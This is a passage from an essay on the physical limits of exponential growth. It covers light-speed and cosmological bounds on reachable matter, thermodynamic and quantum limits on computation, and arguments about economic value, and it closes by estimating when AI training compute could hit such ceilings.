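The last two rows of the table are impossible to reach on time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect the light of all its stars within 89 years, or even 394. Nothing travels faster than light, so any expansion from Earth must stay within our light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent from here and now can reach.

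Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, work out what this means for growth. After t years, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light c has reached a sphere of radius ct. If matter is spread evenly with density ρ, the sphere contains

M(t) = (4/3) × π × ρ × (ct)³

Matter within reach grows as the cube of time. Dividing the rate of increase by the total gives the relative growth rate:

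(dM/dt) / M = 3/t

This rate, 3/t, keeps falling. Doubling every year requires a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, and 3/t drops below that after 4.3 years. It drops below the rate needed for 17% annual growth after 19 years, and for 2% after about 150. A civilisation that had been using only part of what it could reach could grow faster until it caught up with the cubic limit. From then on, each doubling would take 26% as long as the expansion had taken so far. After a century of expansion, the next doubling would take 26 years, and after 100,000 years it would take 26,000.

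Matter is spread unevenly, and almost all of it near us is in the Sun, which light reaches in about eight minutes. The speed of light would therefore hardly restrict yearly doubling during the first 53 years. After that, data centres would need the matter of two Suns within a year and of 16 within four years, before light could reach the nearest other star.

Sending the ships early would not help much. Our neighbourhood has roughly four stars per 1,000 cubic light years, so ships that left today at the speed of light would have reached about 4,600 stars after 65 years. Even if each star were as bright as the Sun, their combined output would be only 12 doublings above the Sun's, and yearly doubling would require that much power by then. Yearly doubling powered by starlight therefore has to end within about 65 years.

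A civilisation could also release energy faster than stars do. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light, a far larger share than nuclear reactions in stars convert. If people could do this with the whole Sun, energy use could keep doubling every year for about 39 years after passing the Sun's present output, by which time the Sun would be gone.

### Why the final total is finite

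Cubic growth has no ceiling, so the speed of light alone would let resources grow without limit, though by a smaller percentage each year. The expansion of the universe adds a ceiling because, in the standard model of cosmology, it is accelerating. Light that leaves Earth today will pass fewer and fewer new galaxies as the gaps between them widen, and it will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

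Ord calls the region inside this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, and in roughly 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will still be within reach.

The Hubble volume is therefore the wrong boundary. Ord points out that its radius, 14.4 billion light years, is smaller than that of the affectable universe. Light can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because the expanding space it has already crossed carries it further. But correcting the boundary hardly changes the argument, because the affectable universe has about 1.5 times the volume, which adds seven months of growth at one doubling a year.

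The speed of the ships matters more. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the matter, which means about ten fewer doublings. Waiting a million years before departure would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

This ceiling depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy accelerating the universe's expansion has a constant density. Ord considers the model well supported but not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the number of galaxies within reach would have no limit. Growth still could not stay exponential, because the speed of light would keep it from growing faster than a power of time.

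### How much computation a joule can buy

Computing power can grow faster than energy use if chips do more with each joule. But this has limits too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of motion never destroy information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

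Chips can't get close to that number of useful operations. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of conventional silicon chips. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and one operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Based on transistors alone, the limit would be about 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors and lose some to leaking currents. Including these lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10^15, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

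A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings, or about 21 years at one doubling every 2.7 years. Ho and colleagues aimed only to estimate the limit to within a factor of ten, but an error of that size would move the date by just nine years.

They deliberately left out reversible computing, which could in principle avoid Landauer's bound. The bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only operations that can be run backwards. Such a computer could recover the energy it puts into each step instead of releasing it as heat. Lloyd notes that engineers have built circuits that partly do this. But in practice computers make errors, and erasing them uses energy. Reversible chips would need a very different design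 from today's, so their progress would form a new S-curve.

### How much a kilogram can compute

Lloyd also calculated the greatest possible speed of a computer that weighs one kilogram. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

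2E / (π × ħ)

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all the computer's mass is available as energy, E = mc² gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second for one kilogram. If it occupies a litre, it can store about 10^31 bits.

Nobody could build such a machine with known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, as much power as the Sun gives off. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, is lower, at about 10^40 operations a second.

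He estimated that if Moore's law continued, computers would go from 10^10 operations a second in 2000 to the ultimate limit in 250 years, though he thought the law highly unlikely to last that long. They would reach the limit for ordinary matter about 70 years sooner.

*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) estimates the most computation that any civilisation could ever do. It assumes that the civilisation sends out machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because space is expanding, only radiation from within half the distance to the horizon can get back, and it loses energy on the way, so about 3.5 × 10^67 joules would arrive. The horizon also gives off extremely faint radiation, which sets a lowest possible temperature for the computer. Dividing the energy by Landauer's minimum at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120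 bits.

From this Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. Their figure is about 2^399, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take just under 600 years. AI would reach the limit much sooner, because many of these doublings have already happened and its training compute grows faster. If the largest training run grew 4.2-fold a year, starting from the size of Grok 4's, and each operation processed only one bit, a single run would exceed the limit for all time after about 150 years.

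To reach even this limit, the computer would have to wait until the universe had cooled almost completely, and then work very slowly to avoid warming itself up. Ord estimates that the background temperature will reach its minimum in about 1.4 trillion years.

### Can value grow without more matter or energy?

The best-known argument from finite resources is about the economy. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* argues that today's economic growth is near its historical peak and cannot last much longer by the standards of human history. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

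Some readers objected that economic growth doesn't require more matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, and people might keep finding ways to improve life with the same resources. Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, that replacing a desktop computer with a chip the size of an atom would save an enormous amount of material but still fall far short of what continued growth would require. Every atom in the galaxy, including that one, would have to be worth more than everything the world now produces.

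Murphy argues that an economy cannot grow forever on a constant supply of energy, because efficiency has limits. If energy use stayed fixed, a 200-fold improvement in the efficiency of conventional chips would allow computing to grow at 2.3% a year for 233 years, but for less than six years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The argument is weaker for the economy as a whole, since people can shift their spending towards things that take little energy. But they would still need some energy, and its price would rise once a tiny share of their income could buy the whole supply.

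Sandberg and Manheim accept that people can arrange matter into ever better forms, and ask how far this could go. Suppose humanity turned all the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings into about 4 × 10^40 people, each producing $1 million of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of everything humanity will produce at today's level, this would be a return of only 0.08% a year. If each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would be only 0.3%. Growth of 2% a year over the same period would multiply the economy by 10^860.

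A critic could answer that the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the amount of matter. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states. If value rose in proportion to the number of states, it could grow exponentially or faster while matter grew only cubically. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the space within reach over 100,000 years could hold 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number far larger than 10^860. But they doubt that storing large numbers is a sensible idea of value. They also argue that value depends on the physical world or on the brains of those who judge it, and both have a finite number of possible states. Value would then have a limit too, though one far above anything the economic calculations suggest.

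### What the limits imply for language models

Exponential growth must end because resources are finite, but a ceiling on resources gives only the latest date at which it could end. If conventional chips reached the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate and used all the sunlight reaching Earth, they could perform about 9 × 10^32 operations a second. A nine-month training run would then take 2 × 10^40 operations, or 4 × 10^13 times as many as Grok 4's. If training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, they would reach that size around 2047, or a ceiling 100 times lower about three years earlier.

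So physics doesn't prevent another ten years of growth at the recent rate, but it doesn't make such growth likely either, because it has nothing to do with whether investors will pay for it. Krauss and Starkman similarly wrote in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the limits they derived might be of more philosophical than practical interest.

We also can't convert a limit on computing into a limit on capability, because nobody knows the smallest number of operations that a given task requires. METR's time horizon has no physical ceiling, but it would become meaningless long before computing reached its own. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every four months for ten years, it would exceed six million years of full-time work, and METR could not time people on a task that long.

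The level at which progress stops is just as uncertain. The ceiling for Earth allows about 45 more doublings of training compute, but growth could end after any number of them. The airspeed record likewise stopped rising well below what physics allows.
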